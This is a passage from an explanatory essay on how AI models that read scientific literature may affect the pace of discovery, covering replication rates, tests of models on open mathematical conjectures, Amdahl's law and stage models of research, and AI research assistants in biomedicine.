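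A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was wrong, since the second laboratory may have made the mistake. The rates are still a reasonable guide to how far a forecaster should trust a published finding. They matter more when a conclusion depends on several findings. If each link in an A–B–C argument has a 46% chance of holding, the chance that both hold is 21%. At psychology's rate of 36%, it is 13%.

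Several independent chains of findings can make a conclusion likely even when each chain is weak. Swanson found eleven connections between magnesium and migraine, and if each had a 21% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be about 93%. The connections were probably not independent, and journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, so the true figure is lower. Even a sound connection doesn't show that the effect is large enough to help a patient, and trials of magnesium have still given mixed results on that.

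This is less of a problem in mathematics, because a reader can check a proof without a laboratory. Errors in mathematics are more often in the questions. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 were mathematically meaningless because they answered a misreading of the problem or a flawed statement of it. In one case the flaw was in Erdős's own paper. Proofs also contain errors, which spread to the results that depend on them. Jiang and colleagues report that in October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from its collection of AI-produced mathematics because they shared one sign error.

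A forecaster can use a count of forgotten answers in mathematics almost unchanged, but should cut a count in laboratory biology by about half. If the count is of conclusions that nobody has yet drawn and that each rest on two laboratory findings, the cut should be about four-fifths, even before anyone has run a trial.

One benefit of wide reading is that a model could connect a finding to a failed attempt to replicate it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) found that only 12% of papers citing a finding after it had failed to replicate mentioned the failure. But most findings have no published replication attempt.

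## Testing whether a well-read model finds anything new

Forgotten answers like those on the Erdős list run out, because each can be found only once. Models that read a whole field can permanently raise its rate of discovery only if they also produce results that no paper contains. Some researchers doubt that reading more will ever lead to such results. Since 2025, several experiments and a series of famous proofs have tested that doubt.

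### The doubt

Thomas Wolf's *The Einstein AI model* is the best-known statement of the doubt that a well-read model can make breakthroughs. Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, was answering Amodei's prediction that AI could fit a century of discoveries into five to ten years. He had been an excellent student who could guess what examiners would ask, but he found that he was a mediocre researcher because he struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks language models have the same weakness, because they fill gaps between things people already know, while a breakthrough starts from a question that contradicts the textbooks. Copernicus proposed that the earth moves around the sun, against nearly everything he had read, and Einstein assumed that light has the same speed for every observer, which still offends common sense.

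Wolf estimates that such shifts happen once or twice a year and account for most of a century's progress. He said in advance that an unusually elegant proof by an AI would not change his mind. Fortune (2025) reports his view that playing Go brilliantly is impressive, but inventing the game was harder.

A related doubt concerns who chooses the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his work "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". A lemma is an intermediate result on the way to a theorem. Litt describes his research as mainly a search for the most basic situation that nobody understands, and only secondarily as problem-solving. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician's essay on AI and discovery, argues that people must still decide what is worth asking,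 and notes that every AI result it lists began with mathematicians who cared about the question.

The way mathematicians use AI fits this. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) examined 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026 and found 1,712 whose authors disclosed a substantive contribution from AI. AI helped construct proofs in 1,225 of them but helped formulate the problem in only 146. Authors may be more likely to forget to credit AI for a suggestion than for a proof, so the true gap is probably smaller.

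How much these doubts matter to a forecaster depends on how progress is measured. A model that never asks an original question could still increase the number of solved problems or approved drugs, because people can go on supplying the questions. But if the measure mostly reflects the rare shifts that Wolf describes, a model that can't produce them adds little.

### Recombination and the missing search

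Wolf's examples break less with the past than they seem to. Aristarchus of Samos had put the sun at the centre about 1,800 years before Copernicus. Wolf also cites CRISPR, which biologists knew as a bacterial immune system before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Their proposal combined a known mechanism with a known need, and Weitzman's growth model treats every new idea as a recombination of this kind. If so, an AI model that has read everything should have an advantage over any person.

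In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggested why models had not yet used their wide reading to find anything new. People's minds wander and sometimes connect two unrelated memories, but a model runs only when somebody gives it a task, so it never compares unrelated facts just to see whether they connect. Gwern proposed a loop in which a program draws two concepts at random from a store, one model looks for a non-obvious link between them, and a second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results go into the store, where they can be combined with other concepts.

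Most pairs are worthless, so the loop is expensive. Gwern guesses, based on the human case, that it could cost up to 20 times as much as the work users ask for, and doubts many would pay for it.

An exhaustive search of a library of n papers compares n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 113 billion for the 476,000 papers in the mathematics library used in the experiment below. At a tenth of a cent per pair, enough for a small model to compare two abstracts, one pass would cost about $113 million, which a large company or a government could afford. The same pass over the 36 million articles in PubMed would cost about $650 billion. Once the mathematics search was finished, checking a new paper against the other 476,000 would cost $476. Comparing only papers on related topics would reduce the cost, but Gwern suspects that the most distant pairs may be the important ones.

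Judging the results is harder than paying for them. Suppose one pair in a million holds an idea worth pursuing, 113,000 in all, and the second model wrongly passes 1% of the rest. It would pass about 1.1 billion bad ideas, so only one in 10,000 of the ideas it passed would be worth pursuing. Weitzman similarly argued that people's capacity to process ideas is what limits growth.

### OEIS Open: adding a library

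*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) directly tested whether a library helps models solve open problems. The problems are conjectures that contributors attached to entries in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue of number patterns. Researchers at Google DeepMind had used the company's Gemini model to pick 500 of these, avoiding famous ones, and to translate them into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Eight dropped out for technical reasons, leaving 492. To solve one, a model had to write a Lean proof that the conjecture was true or that it was false.

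With up to $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of the 492 (30%). GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. The models worked alone and offline, with programming tools and algebra software.

To test whether access to the literature helps, Adamczewski took a random 100 of the conjectures, raised the spending limit to $200 each, and ran the same three models with and without the source files of 476,000 pure-mathematics papers from arXiv. The models did not solve a larger share of the conjectures when they had the papers.

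This null result is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the sample is small. If access to the papers helped as much as the patent libraries did, a score of 39% would rise to about 47%. With 100 conjectures, chance alone can produce a gap of up to 14 points between two such scores. That margin is smaller when both runs use the same conjectures and the three models are pooled, but a gain of about 8 points could still have gone undetected.

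The models had also trained on much of mathematics, and the library stopped at 2022, so it probably contained little that was new to them. The experiment measures how much a model that has already read the field gains from looking things up. To measure the effect of the reading itself, someone would have to train a comparable model without the papers.

Many of the conjectures had no literature to consult. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia lists no links or references for the sequence. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of the set. Some solutions came from calculation. For example, Sun conjectured in 2013 that a certain quantity stays below a limit for every whole number, and a model disproved this by finding a counterexample, 550,172.

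The share of problems solved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no sign of levelling off at $200. On obscure problems that somebody has already stated precisely, the models were limited more by working time than by access to papers.

Reading more can get in the way of solving a problem. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.6 Sol search the web while it worked on 200 recent conjectures. It made a median of 18 searches per problem, and some of its answers read more like literature reviews than attempts at a solution. The researchers turned search off for the later rounds.

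### FrontierMath Erdős: harder problems

The encyclopedia's conjectures are mostly obscure, so success on them is weak evidence that a model can solve problems experts care about. For FrontierMath Erdős, Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his Erdős list in August 2026. He picked the ones that looked hardest and most interesting, and included only those whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it.

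He and Adamczewski gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures. Each attempt had a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and the models had Lean to check the proofs and access to the same 476,000 papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. By the formula used earlier for samples of open questions, solving two out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 10%.

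They then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more conjectures. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in all, compared with about $20,000 for the original run, which produced two. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced no solutions.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | The argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | A counterexample built with linear algebra |
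| 74: infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | Elementary, in three distinct versions |
| 126: prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | Elementary and fairly short, in three distinct versions |
| 548: trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | A short counting argument |
| 571: how many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | The hardest of the five; its relation to earlier work is unclear |

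Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by edges, and trees, which are connected graphs without loops. The conjecture is that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. GPT-6 Astra's proof adds up, over all n! orderings of the points, the number of later points joined to the first. For a graph with m edges, the total is exactly 2m(n − 1)!. Induction shows that if some tree with k points is missing, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. A graph missing such a tree therefore has m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so any graph with more edges contains them all.

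Specialists had worked on most of the 68 problems for decades, so gaps in their reading can hardly explain why they missed such a short proof. All five models had the same library, but only the newest solved anything, which suggests that better reasoning made the difference. A forecaster who credits these solutions to whole-literature reading would overstate its effect.

### The proofs of 2026

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, with at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for a fixed ε above zero. In a simplified version of the proof ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value is enough to disprove the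 conjecture.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, traced which parts of the argument were already known. The grid corresponds to a simple number system, the whole numbers extended by the square root of −1. Richer systems contain more numbers of absolute value 1, and each gives a step of length one from one point of the arrangement to another. Number theorists had already published a similar way of producing such numbers and had proved that suitable systems exist. Coding theorists had used the same systems to design codes and sphere packings, and trying number systems of this kind on the problem was not entirely new. One new step was to let the systems grow without limit instead of counting inside a fixed one.

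This is sophisticated recombination, and it also bears on Wolf's criticism that models never challenge what they have read. Most experts had probably believed the conjecture, so the model had to contradict the consensus in its training data.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is harder to judge. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. He built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's argument depends on a technique from calculus that has no equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be.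 The links are theta lifts, and Claude suggested a length equal to the square root of a quantity X in the argument, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

By this account, a person supplied the starting point and the substitute, and the model supplied the crucial later steps. Alpöge has said he is not yet an expert on the parts Claude worked out. In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. It is still unclear whether this proof contains either. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who ran independent checks, also confirmed a shorter version, of 76,000 lines, in which the ideas should be easier to find.

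Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, which they are still working through. If it holds up, the proof of the hypothesis will be another of the simultaneous discoveries Merton described, and AI will have brought the result forward by months rather than decades.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Mathematicians had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025. A forecaster can't tell how new the method is from how much the theorem implies, and should wait for specialists to compare the proof with the 2025 work before counting it as evidence for or against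 a model's ability to find something new.

The elliptic-curve records are a clearer case of an old method producing new results. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank measures how rich its supply of rational solutions is. According to Quanta Magazine, AI-assisted searches between August and November 2026 raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 by taking further a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have a limit.

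### Failures and contamination

Famous successes are a biased sample. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that developers announce successes and not failures, and often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used and how much people helped. He also raises the problem of contamination, the degree to which earlier literature already contained the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to combining known results in a way that amounts to real research. Even experts can find it hard to place a proof on that spectrum.

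Tao points to First Proof as a better kind of evidence. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions the contributors knew but had never posted online. Thirty experts refereed the answers without knowing who had written them. Seven of the problems received at least one passing answer, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. Jenne and colleagues note that for three problems the argument differed from the contributor's own, so the models were doing more than recovering one fixed argument. They also report that several answers credited earlier work so poorly that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism.

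Jenne and colleagues tested models on ordinary conjectures by drawing one at random from each of 200 recent papers. They ran up to three rounds with successively stronger GPT models, at a median cost of under $2 per attempt in each round. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a check by another copy of the same model.

Much of this was routine. In the first two rounds, an AI reviewer classed about 60% of the counterexamples as ones on any specialist's standard list, and the rest as standard constructions. Some refuted only a careless wording, as when a conjecture about graphs fails for a graph with a single point. In the third round, GPT-6 Astra Pro produced six counterexamples, and the reviewer thought five involved a choice that was not obvious. No expert in the fields checked these verdicts. The models introduced no new definition in 340 of 410 responses,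 a count that doesn't depend on the verdicts. People who start a new subject usually have to introduce new definitions.

### Individual gains and narrower fields

Even if models help each scientist discover more, the field may explore less. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But with AI adoption, the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.6%, and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. James Evans, a co-author, had earlier found a similar narrowing when journals went online.

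Hao and colleagues think that AI draws people towards topics with plenty of data, where it speeds up established work, and away from new topics. Their data cover decades of machine learning, mostly from before language models, so the effect of a model that has read a whole field could differ. The threefold gap in papers can't be a causal estimate, because ambitious scientists are more likely to adopt new tools. Studies of preprints after 2022, which partly adjusted for this, found gains of 7% to 25%.

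Mathematics in 2026 may be repeating the pattern. Jin and colleagues found that combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, accounted for 10% of preprints but 23% of those with a substantive contribution from AI. Partial differential equations, nearly as large a field, accounted for 4% of those with a substantive AI contribution. They can't tell whether the models are better at combinatorics or its mathematicians are more eager to use them. If students and funding follow the easy successes, other subjects will slow down, and a forecaster who looks only at combinatorics will miss the slowdown.

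A multiplier taken from individual scientists is therefore too high for a whole field. Forecasters of a field's progress should track the number of distinct questions answered as well as the total number of answers.

### Tests a forecaster should accept

The best evidence comes from testing a model on a list of open problems fixed in advance. The tester should report every attempt, cap the spending and let the model work without human help. The main run of FrontierMath Erdős meets these conditions, but company announcements don't, even when their theorems are important. A fixed list also gives a success rate, which a forecaster can extend to other open problems selected in the same way.

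After a model solves a problem, researchers still need to search for earlier versions of the idea. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) describes a useful procedure in which a model splits a proposal into separate claims, finds the most similar claims in earlier papers and rates from 1 to 5 how fully they cover each one. The model rejects the proposal only if a single paper has the same core problem and the same core approach. The result depends on how good the search is. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) used AI to grade the novelty of methods in OpenAI's October release, but for some entries the model relied on its own knowledge instead of searching. People kept finding older solutions to Erdős problems, which shows why a verdict of "new" from such a process means little until specialists have searched for themselves.

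Meeting Wolf's objection requires a model whose knowledge cutoff falls before a discovery. Wolf suggested giving such a model a few hints and seeing whether it asks the right questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes close to this test by comparing AI research proposals based on literature up to 2025 with human papers published in 2026. The proposals repeated the earlier literature less than the human papers did, but tended to diverge from both when they committed to a mechanism. This doesn't make them more original, because a proposal that matches no paper may be ahead of its time or wrong, and finding out which requires an experiment.

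Showing that reading the papers helped requires a separate comparison of the same model with and without them. OEIS Open made this comparison for search, using 100 conjectures. A stronger test would use several hundred, choose problems with a substantial literature, and include papers that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff.

The evidence that takes longest to arrive is what other people do with the result. Tao argues that a proof has fully contributed to its field only when mathematicians have understood it, accepted it and worked it into the standard theory. This process has begun for the unit distance disproof. After reading it, the number theorist Will Sawin found a simpler way to do one of its steps, and he and his colleagues published a shorter and more general proof. If the methods behind the 2026 proofs are new, other mathematicians should soon use them to settle questions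 the models were never given.

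## Finding the steps that reading does not speed up

Anyone with enough computing power could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon after its release, because it was written in a language that a computer can verify. But testing a new treatment for liver disease requires growing cells, dosing animals and recruiting patients, and a model that has read every paper on the liver doesn't shorten any of those steps. A forecaster who has estimated how many more ideas a field will get from models reading its literature therefore also needs to know what share of the field's time is spent having ideas.

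### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers faced the same problem when they improved one part of a program and found that the whole ran only slightly faster. Their rule for it is Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes some of its steps s times as fast. If those steps used to take a share p of the time, they now take p/s, while the other steps still take 1 − p. The whole project is then faster by a factor of

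S = 1/(1 − p + p/s)

Even if s is enormous, the untouched steps still take 1 − p, so S can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

The biologist Ran Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies Amdahl's law to biomedicine. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times as fast leaves 95.05% of the original time (0.95 + 0.05/100). A two-year project would finish about five weeks early. The table shows how the result changes with the share of time these steps take.

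| Share of the project that AI speeds up | Whole project, if those steps are 10 times as fast | If they are 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times as fast | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI speeds up half of the work or less, further gains in its speed make little difference overall. Going from 10 to 100 times as fast raises the overall speed by only 9% if AI speeds up 50% of the work, but by 74% if it speeds up 90%.

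The law also implies that, to make a field S times as fast by saving time, AI has to speed up steps that now take at least 1 − 1/S of the total. Amodei's tenfold acceleration of biology would require speeding up steps that take at least 90% of the time. Even the multiplier of 1.2 from the patent libraries would require at least a sixth, more than three times Blekhman's 5%. His figure is illustrative rather than measured, but if it is roughly right, better access must have helped those inventors in some way other than saving reading time.

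### Slow steps in biomedicine

Blekhman lists many things that set the pace of research. Cell lines have to grow, and mouse colonies take many months to breed to the right genotype. In some disease models the animals must also age before they show anything useful. Experiments fail and need repeating, reagents take time to arrive, and shared facilities have waiting lists. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and longer if they must have a rare characteristic.

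Much of the remaining time goes to paperwork. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Universities must approve work on people, animals and dangerous microbes, and their lawyers can take many months to negotiate the sharing of data and materials. Training a scientist to work independently takes years. Journals may need months to find willing reviewers, and revisions can take years.

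Some of these steps use up something scarce, while others only take time. A sequencing machine can run only one sample at a time, so its speed limits how many results a laboratory gets in a year. A grant application under review ties up no equipment, and the scientist who sent it can work on something else. Faster approvals would therefore shorten the wait for each discovery, but that is a one-off gain unless later projects build on earlier ones. Only more capacity, or better use of it, directly raises the number of results per year.

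Blekhman's best example is Capable, a startup that believes in AI. It announced a laboratory that can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, it built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Most of the time saved came from reorganising the laboratory, which supports Blekhman's argument. But the example also shows that a determined organisation can shorten some of the slow steps.

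### Stages that multiply and stages that limit

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, split research into four stages and allow AI to help each stage by a different amount. Their example is a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein.

- **Question.** In each period the team comes up with a question worth pursuing with probability α.
- **Idea.** Given a question, it finds a promising idea with probability βA, where A is the stock of existing ideas. As in the 2019 model, the team searches combinations of old ideas, but it can examine only a tiny part of them. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the number it can examine grows in proportion to A.
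- **Design.** The idea points to a range of possible molecules. A predictive model suggests which to try, and γ is the chance that a suggested molecule passes its test.
- **Testing.** Each scientist runs δ tests per period.

The number of new ideas per scientist is α × βA × γ × δ. Dividing by A gives research productivity, αβγδ, which Bloom and colleagues found to be falling.

Suppose α is 0.5, βA is 0.2, γ is 1% and δ is 100. Each scientist then produces 0.1 new ideas per period. Output would triple if a better predictive model raised γ to 3%, or if robots let each scientist run 300 tests instead of 100. Improving the question stage could at most double output, because α is a probability and can't exceed 1.

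The model multiplies the stages together, so it predicts larger gains than Amdahl's law does. A threefold improvement in γ triples output even if nothing else changes. This assumes that the team always has enough scientists to run every test it wants, which Agrawal and colleagues don't think is true everywhere. In medicine, they expect AI to help most with design, and they suggest that regulation and clinical trials may then limit progress at the testing stage.

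Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build the limit into the formula itself. They treat output Y as a combination of tasks with outputs Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, so each needs the others. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links because the weakest one limits what they produce together.

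At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). If research consists of making hypotheses and testing them, and each task has an output of 10, then Y is 5. If AI multiplies the output of hypotheses by 100, Y rises to 9.9, and with infinitely many hypotheses it would be 10, the output of testing. This is Amdahl's law again, with half the project sped up. As σ falls towards zero, Y approaches the output of the slowest task, and extra hypotheses add nothing. Stages that multiply, as in the model of Agrawal and colleagues, correspond to σ = 1.

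The two groups of economists disagree mainly about σ, and nobody has a good estimate of it for science. Jones and Tonetti cite a study that puts σ between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5, but that concerns machines and workers across the economy, not the stages of a research project. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues informally for a low value. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute and "what hypothesis to test".

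### Choosing what to test

A laboratory runs its slow steps many times, mostly on candidates that fail. Better reading could save laboratory time by reducing the number of failures, even if each experiment takes as long as before. Amdahl's law leaves out this saving because it assumes that the slow steps stay the same when the fast ones improve.

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) describes prioritised search, in which a predictive model gives each candidate a probability of success and researchers test the candidates in order, starting with the most likely to succeed. They stop when they find a success, or when the next candidate's chance of success is too low to justify the cost of the test.

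Suppose ten of 1,000 candidate molecules work, and a laboratory can run 100 tests. If it picks at random, it should find one on average. If it instead tests the top 100 in a model's ranking, and five of the ten are among them, it finds five times as many with the same number of tests. With a perfect ranking, it would find all ten in ten tests.

The saving in time can be just as large. If the laboratory wants only one working molecule and tests one at a time in random order, it will need 91 tests on average. With the ranking, it will need about 17. If a project spends 5% of its time on reading and hypotheses and 95% on tests, it would now take 0.05 + 0.95 × 17/91, or about 23%, of the original time. That is more than four times as fast, whereas Amdahl's law limited the speedup to 1.05 times when AI shortened only the reading. In practice, much of the 95% wouldn't shrink with the number of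 tests, since winning a grant takes as long for 17 experiments as for 91.

Whether a better ranking increases the demand for tests depends on what the tests cost and how many successes people want. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022) work through several cases in *Superhuman Science*.

Suppose every working molecule is worth having. If the laboratory picks molecules at random, each test has a 1% chance of success, so a test is worth running only if it costs less than 1% of the value of a success. With the ranking, each of the first 100 molecules has a 5% chance. If a test costs 3% of the value of a success, the laboratory would have run no tests before the ranking and would now run 100. If a test costs 0.8%, the laboratory would have tested all 1,000 before but now stops after 100, because the remaining 900 have only a 0.6% chance each. Better prediction therefore leads to more tests where they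 are expensive, as in most of medicine, and fewer where they are cheap.

If one success is enough and the laboratory must choose all its tests in advance, a better ranking of molecules can raise or lower the number of tests it runs. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one working molecule, the laboratory needs about 205 tests if it picks molecules at random and 37 if it uses the ranking. But if each test is too expensive to be worth running at a 1% chance of success, the laboratory runs none without a better ranking and some with one.

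Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cavalli, which found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, to validate and interpret its predictions. This is some evidence that good predictions can make more experiments worth doing.

Drugs pass through several screens before the decisive trial, and each screen makes mistakes. Suppose a screen wrongly rejects 20% of good candidates and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones. A candidate with a 1% chance of working has a 7% chance after it passes, and one with a 5% chance has a 30% chance. Ranking candidates well at the start therefore makes those that pass more likely to work, but it doesn't reduce the screens' error rates. Four such screens in a row would reject 59% of the good candidates, however well the laboratory ranked them.

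The speed of tests also affects how much a laboratory gains from a ranking. When tests are slow, researchers run many at once and can't use the results of one to choose the next or to stop early. Agrawal and colleagues show that faster tests help sequential testing more than parallel testing, so a field may settle into either slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence. They see this as a reason to publicly fund self-driving laboratories, in which robots run the experiments that an AI system chooses, and warn that the gains from better prediction may not appear at all without investment in testing capacity.

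Rankings can also be wrong. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million chemical simulations to pick materials that might capture carbon dioxide from the air, and critics replied that the chosen materials would not bind it well. One of the researchers said the aim was to test methods, not to identify materials conclusively. A model that ranks candidates by reading has another weakness, because papers report few failures and many results that don't replicate.

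*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) found another problem in a controlled system with three variables. The AI preferred simple theories and ran tests wherever the candidate theories disagreed. Each is good practice, but together they led the AI to focus on small differences between incomplete theories and miss features that none of them predicted. The paper suggests spreading early experiments across wide unmeasured gaps, then concentrating on any odd results. A laboratory that strictly follows its ranking of experiments would never do this, so it has to reserve some capacity for tests that rank low.

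### Robin and Co-Scientist

In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that read the literature, propose hypotheses and suggest experiments. Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?* gives the example of using them to find new uses for drugs that doctors already prescribe. These drugs are attractive candidates because much of their safety testing is already complete.

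Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist runs a tournament in which AI agents propose hypotheses, argue about them and score them for novelty and feasibility. Researchers at Stanford used it to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, and it suggested vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. They tested the drug on organoids, small clumps of tissue grown from cells. *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that it reduced a fibrosis-related change in how cells package their DNA by 91%. That is a large effect, but the measure is indirect and doesn't show that the drug reduces scarring in a person. A cancer drug's side effects may also be harder to accept in a disease that people live with for decades.

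Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit research laboratory FutureHouse, proposed a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, and researchers tested its candidates in cells. The test shows how a laboratory's limits affect what an AI system can find out. A reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out that Robin had proposed using primary retinal cells, taken directly from tissue, and fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells. The laboratory used a standard cell line and beads instead, because they were available and quick. So the result comes from a quicker experiment than the one Robin proposed, and it is a long way from a trial in patients.

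In both cases, people decided which proposals to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that experts chose which of Co-Scientist's hypotheses to test in the laboratory. The two papers therefore don't show how well the systems' own rankings would have done.

One case does test a ranking. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Before they published, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five explanations within two days. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the top one matched what his team had been trying to prove, that the bacteria take tails from viruses and use them to enter new species. Penadés thinks having the idea at the start would have saved his team years. This is more impressive than a literature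 search, but it is a single case chosen by the developer, and Penadés already knew the answer, which may have influenced how he described the problem. Even if his team had started with the right hypothesis, they would still have had to run the experiments that confirmed it.

The same reader suggested a better test that requires few extra experiments. A laboratory that screens a system's top candidates could include two or three that the system ranked low, and repeat this over many screens. The difference in success rates between the two groups would show how much the ranking adds. A forecaster needs that number to replace the invented "five in the first 100".

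### How each field verifies a result

The value of more ideas depends on how quickly somebody can find out which ones are right. The times in this table are rough.

| Field | What settles a result | Time | What AI or automation has changed | What still limits the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker, or expert readers | Hours or days by computer, months or years by readers | Models find proofs and write them in checkable form | Experts' time |
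| Machine learning | An experiment on a computer | Minutes to weeks | Agents write the code and run the experiments | Computing power and good benchmarks |
| Laboratory biology | Experiments in cells, tissue or animals, then replication | Weeks to years | Models choose designs, and robots run some routine tests | Animals, samples and equipment |
| Clinical medicine | Trials in patients and a regulator's decision | Years | Better choice of what to try | Recruiting patients and waiting for outcomes |

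Mathematics has the fastest check, but only when somebody has written the proof in a language such as Lean. The check establishes only that the proof is correct. Agrawal and colleagues point out that mathematicians still have to judge whether the result is a worthwhile contribution. The mathematics surge of 2026 is a poor guide to other fields because mathematics is the one subject where a model can propose an answer and have it checked entirely on a computer.

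Machine learning comes next, along with other work that runs entirely on computers. Google's ERA, which *Nature* published on the same day as Co-Scientist, writes and scores thousands of versions of a program. Tech Times reports that it produced 14 models for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions that beat the US government's combined forecast, and 40 methods of analysing single cells that beat the best human methods on a public leaderboard. This kind of search needs a score to improve, but improving the score may not tell biologists what they want to know. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Google economist Mihai Codreanu says that even these fields are limited by the cost of large simulations and the supply of good data and benchmarks. Machine learning experiments can also be very large, so researchers with more ideas to test end up queuing for chips.

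Laboratory biologists check ideas with experiments. *Scaling Science* (2026) lists the constraints as samples, instruments and the time that reactions and cultures take. Robots ease some of these constraints. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford, says that automation still covers a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be too expensive for most groups.

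Clinical medicine changes least. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that designing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. Suppose six of those ten years go to trials and approval. If AI designed the molecule instantly, the drug would still take six years, so development would be 1.7 times as fast. Drugs would arrive four years earlier, but the yearly number of approvals would rise only if companies also ran more trials or picked better drugs for them.

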